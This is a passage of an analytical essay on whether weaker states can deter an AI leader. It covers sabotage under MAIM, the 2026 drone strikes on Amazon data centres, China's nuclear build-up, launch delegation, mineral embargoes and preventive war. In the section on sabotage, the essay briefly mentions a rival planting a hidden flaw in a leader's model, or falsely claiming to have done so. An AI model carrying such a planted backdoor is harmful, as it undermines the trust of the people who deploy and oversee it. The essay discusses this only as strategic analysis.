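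Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would reduce the danger by giving states a reason to accept inspections and checks on where chips are. Their first point is fair, but MIRI points out a gap in the second. The follower is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections it cannot tell which projects to threaten. It could threaten other assets until the leader lets inspectors in, but the leader would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

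The difficulty is smaller while the United States leads. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is "shockingly lax" and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies publish many of their models, but their laboratories are harder to infiltrate. China can probably follow an American project fairly well today, but it would see much less if Washington put its best laboratories under military secrecy.

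### Does it know when to act?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI development has no red line (an act that a state has said it will not tolerate) as clear as a nuclear launch. A launch is unmistakable, and everyone knows that it calls for a response. But the leader in AI can enlarge its training runs and automate a little more research each month without ever doing anything that seems to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

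Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is one clear enough line, between research in which people use AI as an assistant and fully autonomous AI research, which they call "intelligence recursion". They think a rival would clearly be justified in disrupting a huge fleet of AI systems that were designing the next generation by themselves.

MIRI considers this line too late. A system that can write software on its own may need few changes before it can do AI research on its own, and writing software is an ordinary use of AI. The weaker state would have to detect the switch to research and respond before the research produced anything decisive. Abecassis thinks a decisive result could take as little as days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. Developers have also been unable to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and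 they often make a model more capable after its training has ended. A foreign government would find such changes even harder to judge.

Gradual automation is already visible. In July 2026, OpenAI reported a surge in internal coding by AI. This was a large step towards automation, but another government could not easily have treated it as crossing a threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft but is more careful because of that uncertainty.

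Neither example quite fits. Both sides notice a power cut or a jet crossing a border, even if they disagree about how serious it is. The automation of research may take place entirely inside one company's network, with no event for the other side to notice. The examples show that a state can be vague about how it will respond, but they offer less support for being vague about what would trigger the response.

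MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Chip plants and data centres are easier to monitor and stop, though the world would have to give up or postpone some benefits of AI. The United States already has many such data centres, so a follower that adopted this line would be demanding that the leader dismantle data centres, which is compellence and usually harder than deterrence.

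### How much delay can sabotage cause?

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known attempt to slow a strategic programme by cyber sabotage. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It damaged Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but only about 11 per cent of those it could have hit, according to a figure cited by MIRI. Iran replaced the broken machines, and within about a year it was enriching uranium faster than before the attack. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years.

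Stuxnet took years to prepare, so a follower that waited until the leader pulled ahead would be too late to begin a similar operation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect military cyber units to prepare such attacks well in advance, because that is their job. Stuxnet also did not end Iran's enrichment programme. After milder means had failed to stop it, Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment sites in June 2025. They could do so without fear of a nuclear reply, whereas China would have to fear one if it attacked American data centres.

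An AI project can recover from some kinds of sabotage more easily than a centrifuge plant can. Its developers save copies of a model during training and watch its performance closely. If they discover tampering, they can return to the last good copy and lose only the work done since. An attack on the chips is harder to undo, but the chips may be of several types and belong to different operators, whose staff can cut the power once they notice the damage. For these reasons, MIRI expects sabotage to slow a project rather than end it.

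In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, players act out a crisis between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. He admits that the sample is limited, and such games reflect what their designers and players believe about AI.

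Whether a delay reverses the lead depends on what the leader still has. Suppose the leader is 4 months ahead of its rival when an attack closes its main data centres for 6 months. If its trained models and research are lost or unusable throughout, it makes no progress and ends up 2 months behind. If they are permanently lost, it must also repeat old work and falls further behind. But if it still has its models and some chips elsewhere, its researchers can continue. If they work at half their usual speed, the leader loses 3 months and stays 1 month ahead.

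| Attack on a leader that is 4 months ahead | Progress lost | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils a training run, and the developers return to a copy from two weeks earlier | 0.5 months | 3.5 months ahead |
| Closes data centres for 6 months, while research continues elsewhere at half speed | 3 months | 1 month ahead |
| Closes data centres for 6 months and leaves models and research unusable | 6 months | 2 months behind |
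| Does the same, but the leader's counterattack costs the follower 6 months too | 6 months each | 4 months ahead |

The follower could make a model unusable without destroying it. Delaney suggests that it could plant a hidden flaw, or just claim to have planted one, so that the leader no longer trusts the model with military tasks. Making the claim takes almost no resources. A real flaw could also endanger the follower, if it acted partly because it feared that the leader would lose control of its AI.

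The threat of sabotage might not deter the leader from pursuing an AI project, even if the resulting delay would put it behind. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers, make this point in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The leader loses the project if it stops, or if it continues and the follower succeeds in sabotaging it. So it may as well continue, since the sabotage might fail.

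This is a good objection to threats of minor sabotage, because a leader risks little by continuing if the worst outcome is a spoiled training run. It is weaker against threats of more violent attacks, which would take more from the leader than complying would. A leader that gives up autonomous AI research can still use its data centres to sell ordinary AI, but it would lose that business too if the data centres were burned down. More violent threats are therefore stronger deterrents, but carrying them out is also more likely to start a war.

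Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined leader. Fear of sabotage would push the leader towards less risky kinds of research and make it spend money on protection instead of AI. They want to delay a destabilising project for some years, until states can agree on limits and check that others keep them. A series of delays might be enough for that, but each attack would help the leader learn how to prevent the next.

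### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The 2026 war with Iran showed how much damage a physical attack can do to data centres. AFP's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reported that in early March drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another came down close to a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage and power failures, and water from the firefighting did further harm. In mid-September, more than six months later, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline.

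A much weaker state can therefore use drones to put an American company's data centres out of action for longer than the present American lead in AI. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) adds that data centres are hard to hide and that their guards, fences and cameras protect against intruders but not against missiles.

The disruption to Amazon's customers was local and much smaller than the damage to the buildings. Amazon advised them to move their work to other parts of the world. The company has data centres in 39 regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that others can take over when one fails. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing a single data centre would matter relatively little, but that losing several in one zone could leave too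 little capacity for all the work.

A large training run is harder to move than a website. It needs many chips working closely together, and a company may have only a few sites big enough. Losing one of these sites could harm an AI project more than losing three ordinary data centres harmed Amazon.

The strikes are much weaker evidence of whether a state would attack to stop an AI project. Iran was already at war, the sites were within easy reach, and they provided cloud computing to ordinary customers. China would have to attack targets across the Pacific, and if it did so in peacetime, it would be starting a war.

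### Dispersal, hardening and AI-driven research

The leader can make sabotage harder by spreading its project over many sites or by fortifying a few. Wildeford and Delaney think a determined government might train its models in dispersed or underground data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this will be practical soon, because the largest data centres take up so much space and give off so much heat. They also expect any serious protection to use up time and money that the leader needs for the race.

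Time is probably the harder constraint. A data centre takes more than a year to build, so a leader with a four-month lead cannot wait until it is ahead to start hardening its facilities. It must have started years earlier, when the threat seemed remote and the cost was easy to avoid. Spare capacity must also be ready in advance, because chips in a second location help only if they are installed before an attack destroys the first.

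People who want MAIM to be stable would prefer the leader to leave its projects exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja say that heavy hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, would confirm a state's hostile intentions. Delaney lists measures the United States could take if it preferred MAIM to a race. It could build data centres far from other important sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch its projects and disrupt them without missiles. But weak security would also let in thieves, including criminals and states that have no interest in stability, and a government would have trouble explaining to voters why it had left its most valuable technology unprotected.

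Frelinger and Mueller, who proposed the "AGI Rideout" strategy, recommend almost the opposite. They see resilience partly as a way to deter conflict, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

During the Cold War, hidden submarines and hardened silos made both sides safer because they left less to gain from striking first. Protecting AI projects might have the same effect if each side fears an attack on its computers. But if the follower fears the leader's project itself, protecting that project would make it more frightening and give the follower a reason to attack before the protection is finished. Protection therefore seems safer when the leader also accepts limits on what it builds, as Mazarr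 suggests.

AI-driven research would make these choices more urgent. In the earlier example, where AI triples the speed of research, a leader that stops for six months loses 18 months of progress at the old pace. If the follower keeps working and gets the same speed-up when it reaches the leader's level, it ends up two calendar months ahead, which equals six months of progress at the old pace. This makes sabotage more valuable to the follower and a counterattack more valuable to the leader. Old intelligence also becomes less useful, because a report that is two months out of date would miss six months of progress at the old pace.

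A model that can do research is also harder to stop once the leader has trained it. Training requires many closely connected chips, but copies of the finished model can run separately, so the leader could spread them across data centres, including some in other countries, and keep backups offline. It would still need large sites for experiments and for training the next model, so the follower could slow the research by attacking those. But the follower's best chance to stop the project altogether would come before the first such model was complete, when the evidence that the project was dangerous would also be weakest.

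### Could the follower attack without starting a war?

The leader can threaten to punish sabotage, which Wildeford and Delaney think may be the biggest problem for MAIM. The first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear strategy that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. Washington could make the threat more explicit by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. Chinese leaders might then decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

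Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. The leader has less reason to build a project that will probably malfunction, whoever is responsible. An anonymous attack is also less likely to provoke retaliation, so their answer is a reasonable defence of covert sabotage.

It conflicts with another part of their argument, though. They say that in the worst case, the leader would learn which projects are unacceptable from early attacks, but this requires the leader to know who attacked. If China sabotages a training run secretly, American engineers may blame a software fault or another country, and the government learns nothing about what China will tolerate. Making its responsibility clear would teach the government more but also tell it whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney add that advanced AI could imitate another state's methods, so the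 leader might punish the wrong state.

The two sides also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the description fits the bid for dominance better, and sabotage would be self-defence. Governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that Mutual Assured Destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But the first state to attack a data centre in peacetime would be acting before its rival had accepted the new norm. Because data centres also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, the rival could easily see an attack on an AI project as an attack on the whole country.

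Delaney gives some reasons to think the United States would nevertheless back down. American voters care a great deal about avoiding nuclear war and little about dominating the world through AI. If China were frightened enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its own AI too, and an American president could present the slowdown as a safety decision. But hawks might successfully portray any concession as weak. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might ignore a serious one.

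Delaney's probabilities imply a 42 per cent chance that China both fears losing its power and carries out sabotage that sets American AI back by at least six months. He estimates that the United States gives way in three-fifths of those cases, which produces his 25 per cent. In the rest, about 17 per cent of all cases, China has attacked and the United States has refused to stop. Some of these cases might settle into the slow exchange of sabotage that Abecassis saw in his exercises, with both projects still running, but others could lead to war between two nuclear powers.

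## What other means of deterrence do weaker states have?

A follower that cannot stop the leader's AI project, or is afraid to attack it, can still try to deter the leader from exploiting its lead. It can strengthen its nuclear forces, withhold goods the leader needs, threaten other things the leader values, or align with other states. These methods do not require good AI, so they are open to Russia and North Korea as well as China.

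### China's nuclear build-up

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, roughly three times as many as the Pentagon counted in 2020. Since then, China has started building about 350 missile silos. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

That forecast is uncertain. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that production had slowed, and it no longer repeats an earlier projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads but would have to produce more to build many beyond that. American intelligence has also badly overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 it projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China has still not reached.

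The new silos would make a disarming strike harder. China has 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and Kristensen and colleagues think a little over 300 of them may have missiles so far. The earlier 300-launcher example used assumptions that favour the attacker, with the strike destroying 95 per cent of launchers and missile defences stopping 90 per cent of the surviving warheads. On the same assumptions, if China filled the remaining launchers, with one warhead per missile, the chance that no warhead got through would fall from 22 to about 9 per cent.

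Even an empty silo helps deter an attack if the attacker cannot tell it from a full one. The Pentagon says China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 silos in its three northern fields, but Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no widespread loading. An attacker who could not tell which silos were full would have to target all 320, which would take 640 warheads at two per silo. However, American spy satellites are more capable than commercial ones, and better AI might pick out the full silos. Some of the missiles might also fail to launch. According to American intelligence reports from 2024, corruption had left China with silo lids that did not open properly.

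### Whether AI explains the build-up

AI probably had little to do with China's original decision to expand its nuclear arsenal. Work on the silo fields began by March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The Chinese State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) lists military AI, missile defence, space and cyberspace among developments that are changing the balance between offence and defence, but does not connect any of them to the number of Chinese warheads. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that the white paper never explicitly explains the build-up, and that it comes closest when it cites American nuclear forces and missile defence as a cause.

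Outsiders therefore have to infer China's reasons for building more nuclear weapons. Chinese analysts have long pointed to American missile defence, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) adds a possible war over Taiwan and Xi Jinping's wish for greater national power. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks Chinese leaders believed that looking weak was inviting American assertiveness, and that they wanted to shake American confidence in the United States' overall dominance, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*. If he is right, a growing American lead in AI would give them another reason to build more.

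Chinese specialists already discuss AI as a threat to their country's deterrent. According to China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, they argue that AI makes nuclear forces easier to find and strike, so China needs more mobile missiles that are better at getting through defences. They also recommend backup networks and a layout that is harder for hackers to map. An article in the Chinese military's newspaper warned that swarms of drones could destroy China's ability to retaliate. Other Chinese experts reply that drones with conventional explosives cannot destroy hardened silos and lack the range to hunt launchers in remote mountains. AI may well influence the next stage of China's nuclear build-up more than it did the first.

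### Launching sooner, or without the leader's order

New warheads and silos take years to build. A much faster way for a government to protect its ability to retaliate is to change when its forces may launch and who may give the order.

The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese officers call "early warning counterstrike". China had probably put five early-warning satellites into orbit by early 2025. In an exercise in 2021, a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. Cheng thinks China is likely to adopt the posture. Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious, because the satellites and drills would also help China disperse its forces in a crisis. China is thought to keep nearly all its warheads in storage, away from the missiles,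 and it would have to mount at least some of them on missiles before it could launch within minutes.

North Korea has moved towards delegating nuclear launch authority, at least on paper. In September 2022 it passed a law on its nuclear forces (Davenport, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, 2022). The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quotes a clause under which a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The country's revised constitution also lets Kim Jong Un delegate authority for a nuclear counterstrike, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026). "Automatically" may mean only that officers have standing orders, not that a machine would decide.

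*North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) suggests that North Korea wants to deter an attack on its leadership. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, told The News that the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's leaders were "the wake-up call". AI that made such strikes easier would give other governments the same incentive to delegate authority.

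The main precedent for automating a launch is Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand". By most accounts it was only partly automatic. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, officers in a deep bunker could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far any state has gone toward automating launch, and SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arsenals, reports growing uncertainty about the use of AI in nuclear command systems.

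Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement still allows AI to sort warning data and suggest responses. Some Chinese experts hope AI would separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Others point out that there is little data on nuclear attacks to train it on, and that an enemy could feed it false signals or fake recordings of leaders. Such deception is a serious problem for a follower, because its weaker AI would have to detect deception by the leader's AI.

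### The danger of accidental war

The quickest ways to protect a state's ability to retaliate after a sudden attack also make an accidental war more likely. Launch on warning leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm, and delegating launch authority gives more people the power to start a war. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that smaller changes carry similar risks, because mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and crews that use their radios less to avoid interception are harder to control.

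Suppose a warning system produces five serious false alarms a year, and officials who have time to check would launch by mistake after one in 10,000 of them. Over 20 years, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 1 per cent. If having less time to check makes a mistake ten times as likely, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. If a deliberate attack and a mistaken launch would be equally disastrous, a policy of launching faster is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an attack over those 20 years by more than 8 percentage points. Few governments could plausibly expect so large a reduction unless they already thought an attack was quite likely.

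A dead hand is a partial exception. Leaders who trust it can wait out a doubtful warning, because they know retaliation will follow even if they die. But they accept the risk that the system, or the officers who run it, will mistake an accident for the destruction of the country.

Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* says China's top leaders have always kept tight control of its nuclear arsenal to prevent unauthorised use, even when this made the arsenal less likely to survive an attack. Cheng expects Xi to remain reluctant to delegate control, because Xi has purged the missile force's leadership and seems to doubt the force's reliability.

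Extra warheads, tunnels and decoys give some protection without putting forces on a hair trigger. Kristensen and colleagues note that a larger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about a first strike and so less likely to overreact. But these safer measures mostly take a long time to put in place. If an AI breakthrough suddenly endangered a follower's forces, the follower might have time only for dangerous measures such as a hair trigger. An early build-up by the follower is therefore probably safer for the leader too, even though it looks threatening.

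### Withholding supplies

China also has strong economic leverage through its mineral exports. It produced 91 per cent of the world's refined magnet rare earths in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), and supplied 99 per cent of its gallium, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*. Manufacturers need these materials for electric motors, missile guidance, radar and some chips. China began restricting gallium exports in August 2023, and restrictions on germanium and antimony followed, according to Tom's Hardware. The table shows three later rounds of controls.

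| Introduced | What China restricted | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027, but exporters still need licences and cannot sell to the American military |
| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them | Not covered by the suspensions |
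| October 2025 | Added more rare earths, battery materials and industrial diamonds, and required licences for foreign products containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's October rules on rare-earth exports had the quickest effect. President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*), but about three weeks later he and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. It also reportedly agreed to delay the "Affiliates Rule", which would have extended its export controls to companies half-owned by blacklisted firms (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export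 Controls*, 2025).

China also made concessions, suspending the new controls, dropping a 24 per cent tariff and promising to buy American soybeans, so the deal does not show what its minerals could have achieved alone. Trump still refused to sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the American product that mattered most to the AI race. China's controls brought relief from some recent American measures but left the main source of the American lead intact.

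The truce is also fragile. In November 2026, the two governments extended it by only two months, while American officials complained that China had not delivered all the minerals it had promised. Later that month, Washington announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The remaining licence requirements allow Chinese officials to slow shipments again without announcing a new ban.

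An embargo may be too slow to matter if the AI lead is short. If the leader has a six-month stockpile and a four-month lead, it runs short two months after the follower has caught up. An embargo is more useful against a leader that needs years to turn better AI into drones, missiles and factories. Suspending an embargo gives the leader time to build up stocks and find other suppliers, which weakens the next threat. AI might help find substitutes sooner, but companies would still have to build the mines and refineries.

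Several American partners control even narrower bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Refusing to supply the United States would badly damage its AI industry, but these companies depend on American components, software and customers, and Taiwan relies on American military help. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments therefore have much more reason to bargain quietly than to impose an embargo.

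Energy embargoes have a poor record. Arab states cut off oil to the United States in 1973 because it was arming Israel. They ended the embargo five months later, when Israel still held most of the territory it had taken in 1967. Russia cut most of its pipeline gas to the European Union in 2022, and European countries found other suppliers and kept arming Ukraine. Both embargoes were very expensive for the buyers, but neither made them abandon a policy they thought important.

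### Threats to allies, bases and infrastructure

A follower can also threaten American forces abroad and the countries that host them. China has about 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, though most have no nuclear mission. With conventional warheads, these missiles could damage air bases and ports in Japan or on Guam. This threat is useful in disputes too small for a nuclear threat to be believable. If the leader used its superiority to seize a disputed reef, for example, it might lose ships and aircraft worth far more than the reef.

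Better AI would weaken these threats more than it would weaken a large nuclear arsenal. A base is much easier to defend than a continent, and a few missiles that get through would not cause a national catastrophe. The leader could also use AI to find and destroy conventional launchers, without needing to destroy them all. But if its attack hit nuclear forces by mistake, it could start a nuclear war. China's DF-26 missile can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and Chinese officials have said privately that China might use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons struck its nuclear forces.

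A weaker state could also threaten the leader's infrastructure at home. American security agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications companies, and had kept access to some for at least five years. The agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. A leader with much better AI might find the hackers and remove them, perhaps without China knowing that it could no longer carry out its threat. Undersea cables are harder to protect, since a ship can cut one by dragging its anchor, but companies can usually repair them within weeks.

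### Alignment and the middle powers

Followers can also combine their deterrents, as Russia and China together are harder to disarm than either one alone. If the leader had a 90 per cent chance of disarming each, and the two outcomes were independent, its chance of disarming both would be 81 per cent. It would also have to attack both at once or give one of them time to prepare. Hans Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that part of the Russian establishment welcomes China's build-up because it helps Russia against the United States. Russia and China do not need a formal alliance to benefit in this way, because American planners already have to consider both arsenals.

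Non-nuclear states get less protection from such alignments. The white paper says that China has never provided a "nuclear umbrella", a promise to defend another country with nuclear weapons. A country that sided with China against an American AI lead could therefore expect trade, technology and diplomatic support, but not a Chinese nuclear threat on its behalf.

The middle powers in AI include the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. Segal says they hope to become strong in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or data centres, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters and China had about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for everyone else.

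The middle powers can still refuse things the leader wants. The United States needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to keep chipmaking equipment from China, and it needs bases in Asia to fight there. The Gulf states can offer energy and sites for data centres, or withhold them. A middle power could also buy Chinese AI, or run open-weight models that no foreign company can switch off. Segal warns that American companies could cut weaker states off from their models in a dispute over tax or regulation. Each cutoff would give other countries more reason to seek alternatives.

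Refusals work best when several countries act together. If one Gulf state turns away a data centre, its neighbour may accept it. The leader can exploit this by offering better terms to the first country that agrees, and an AI boom would give it more money to do so.

### What each state can do

The table compares these methods against an opponent with much better AI.

| Method | Who can use it | How soon it helps | Could the leader neutralise it? | Main risk of accident |
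|---|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and silos | Nuclear states | Years | Probably not against a large arsenal | An arms race |
| Dispersing launchers and submarines | Nuclear states with mobile forces | Hours to days | Partly, with better tracking | The leader mistakes it for preparation to attack |
| Launch on warning | States with early-warning systems | Years to build, then minutes | Perhaps, by blinding or deceiving the sensors | A false alarm |
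| Delegated or automated launch | Any nuclear state | Days for new orders, years for a machine | Only by destroying the weapons too | An unauthorised or mistaken launch |
| Withholding supplies | China and states that supply chips or energy | Weeks to years, depending on stocks | Yes, but slowly | Few direct military risks |
| Threats to bases, allies and infrastructure | Many states, including some without nuclear weapons | Minutes to weeks, if prepared | To a large extent | A limited attack that hits nuclear forces or looks like a larger one |
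| Alignment with other states | All | Months to years | Partly, with money and pressure | A partner's dispute draws others into war |

China is the only follower that can use every method on a large scale, so it has the least need for the riskiest ones. It can afford more warheads, and it can respond to pressure by restricting mineral exports, without threatening war.

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, but Russia had roughly 5,460 nuclear warheads in 2025, slightly more than the United States. Russia can protect its most important interests with nuclear weapons and harass NATO countries with sabotage and cyberattacks. Its main weakness is that it has no significant AI industry.

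North Korea has the strongest incentive to delegate launch authority or fire early, because its arsenal is small and an attacker would have few launchers to destroy. Defending against even this small force would be expensive. Winter-Levy cited a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American missile shield that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles.

A non-nuclear state can make an AI leader take greater losses to get what it wants, but it usually cannot protect its survival this way. It could build nuclear weapons, but this would take most countries years and might provoke an attack before the weapons were ready. Otherwise it needs a nuclear ally. For Japan, South Korea and much of Europe, that ally is the United States, which is also the state most likely to have the decisive lead.

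## Would a state that is falling behind go to war first?

A follower that can deter the leader today may doubt that it will still be able to in five years, and may decide to fight while its chances are better. This would be a preventive war. It differs from the rush to strike first that Fearon fears in a nuclear crisis, because the attacker only has to expect to be weaker later, even if it doesn't think its rival is about to attack. A preventive war could also go much further than sabotage. The follower might try to wreck the leader's AI industry, seize territory, or force a settlement that the leader would find hard to reverse.

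### Why promises fail

War damages both sides, so there is usually a bargain that both governments would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers was bluffing, since a government that exaggerates its strength can lead its rival to misjudge how a war would go. Another was the commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can offer generous terms, but no court or police force can make it honour them afterwards. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell developed this point, arguing that even governments that know exactly how strong they both are and will be may fight when the balance of power is about to shift far and fast.

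Suppose the leader and the follower dispute something worth 1 unit a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would keep it for the remaining years. The follower would have a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance from next year, when the leader's new AI-enabled forces are ready.

- War now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the follower, minus what the war costs it.
- Peace is worth at most 1 this year, if the leader concedes everything. After that the follower can enforce almost nothing, because a war over the last nine years would be worth only 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 before its cost.

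The follower therefore fights if war would cost it less than 4.

A binding promise would prevent this war. If the leader could guarantee the follower half the stake every year, the follower would get 5 without fighting, and the leader would also get 5 and avoid its own losses. A smaller guarantee might be enough. If the follower's losses in a war would be 1, it would get 4 by fighting. It would get the same from the whole stake this year and a third of it in each later year. The leader would gladly promise that now, but next year it would have little reason to keep its word.

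Nuclear weapons can prevent the war without any promise from the leader. If the follower would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange, and the war has a 5 per cent chance of becoming nuclear, the follower's expected loss from escalation is 5. It then keeps the peace even though it expects to lose nearly everything in dispute.

The follower's own nuclear weapons would also protect it later, which the example leaves out. Suppose that fighting next year would do the leader 5 units' worth of damage. War would then be worth 0.9 × 9 − 5 = 3.1 to the leader, so it would gain nothing by attacking if the follower gave up 3.1 and kept the other 5.9. The follower therefore has much less reason to fight now if it trusts that its second strike will survive. If it expects to lose its second strike, it has a strong reason to fight now, unless its weapons can already make war too destructive.

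The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose the follower's chance of winning falls by only 0.05 a year. War next year would be worth 0.45 × 9 = 4.05 before its cost, so the follower can accept a concession worth 1 this year and still threaten a war worth almost as much as before. Together, the concession and the threat are worth slightly more than fighting now. The same is true in every later year, so the follower never does better by attacking, even though it ends up just as weak.

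### When states attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this reasoning to AGI. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter issue by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes its four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well a preventive attack would work, what the state would lose by attacking, and whether it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable. The last includes the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war.

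Past decisions to attack or hold back fit these variables fairly well. In 1914 German generals expected Russia to finish a large military expansion by about 1917. They thought war with Russia was coming anyway and preferred to fight it before then, though historians still argue over how much this contributed to the First World War. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China could test a bomb. They decided against it, partly because some of them thought a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little.

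Israel did attack in 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so Israel had little reason to fear retaliation. Iraq then began a larger, secret nuclear programme, so the attack didn't end the danger.

The most encouraging precedent is the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Its generals warned that it was falling behind the United States in electronics and precision weapons, and its economy was too weak for it to catch up. It had far more reason to expect decline than Germany had in 1914, yet it negotiated arms reductions and gave up its position in Eastern Europe. It could do this fairly safely because it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. The precedent would be much less reassuring if AI also threatened the nuclear weapons of the state that was falling behind.

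AI could be worse than any of these cases on the first variable. Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, followers have time to catch up and the pressure to attack is weaker.

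The next two variables make war less likely. Osirak was a single building, but Mazarr points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and researchers would still know how to build the models afterwards. The attacker would also have to expect retaliation from a nuclear power.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. They repeat both conclusions in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. So the state most likely to start a preventive war may be the leader, once it sees that it is about to lose its monopoly.

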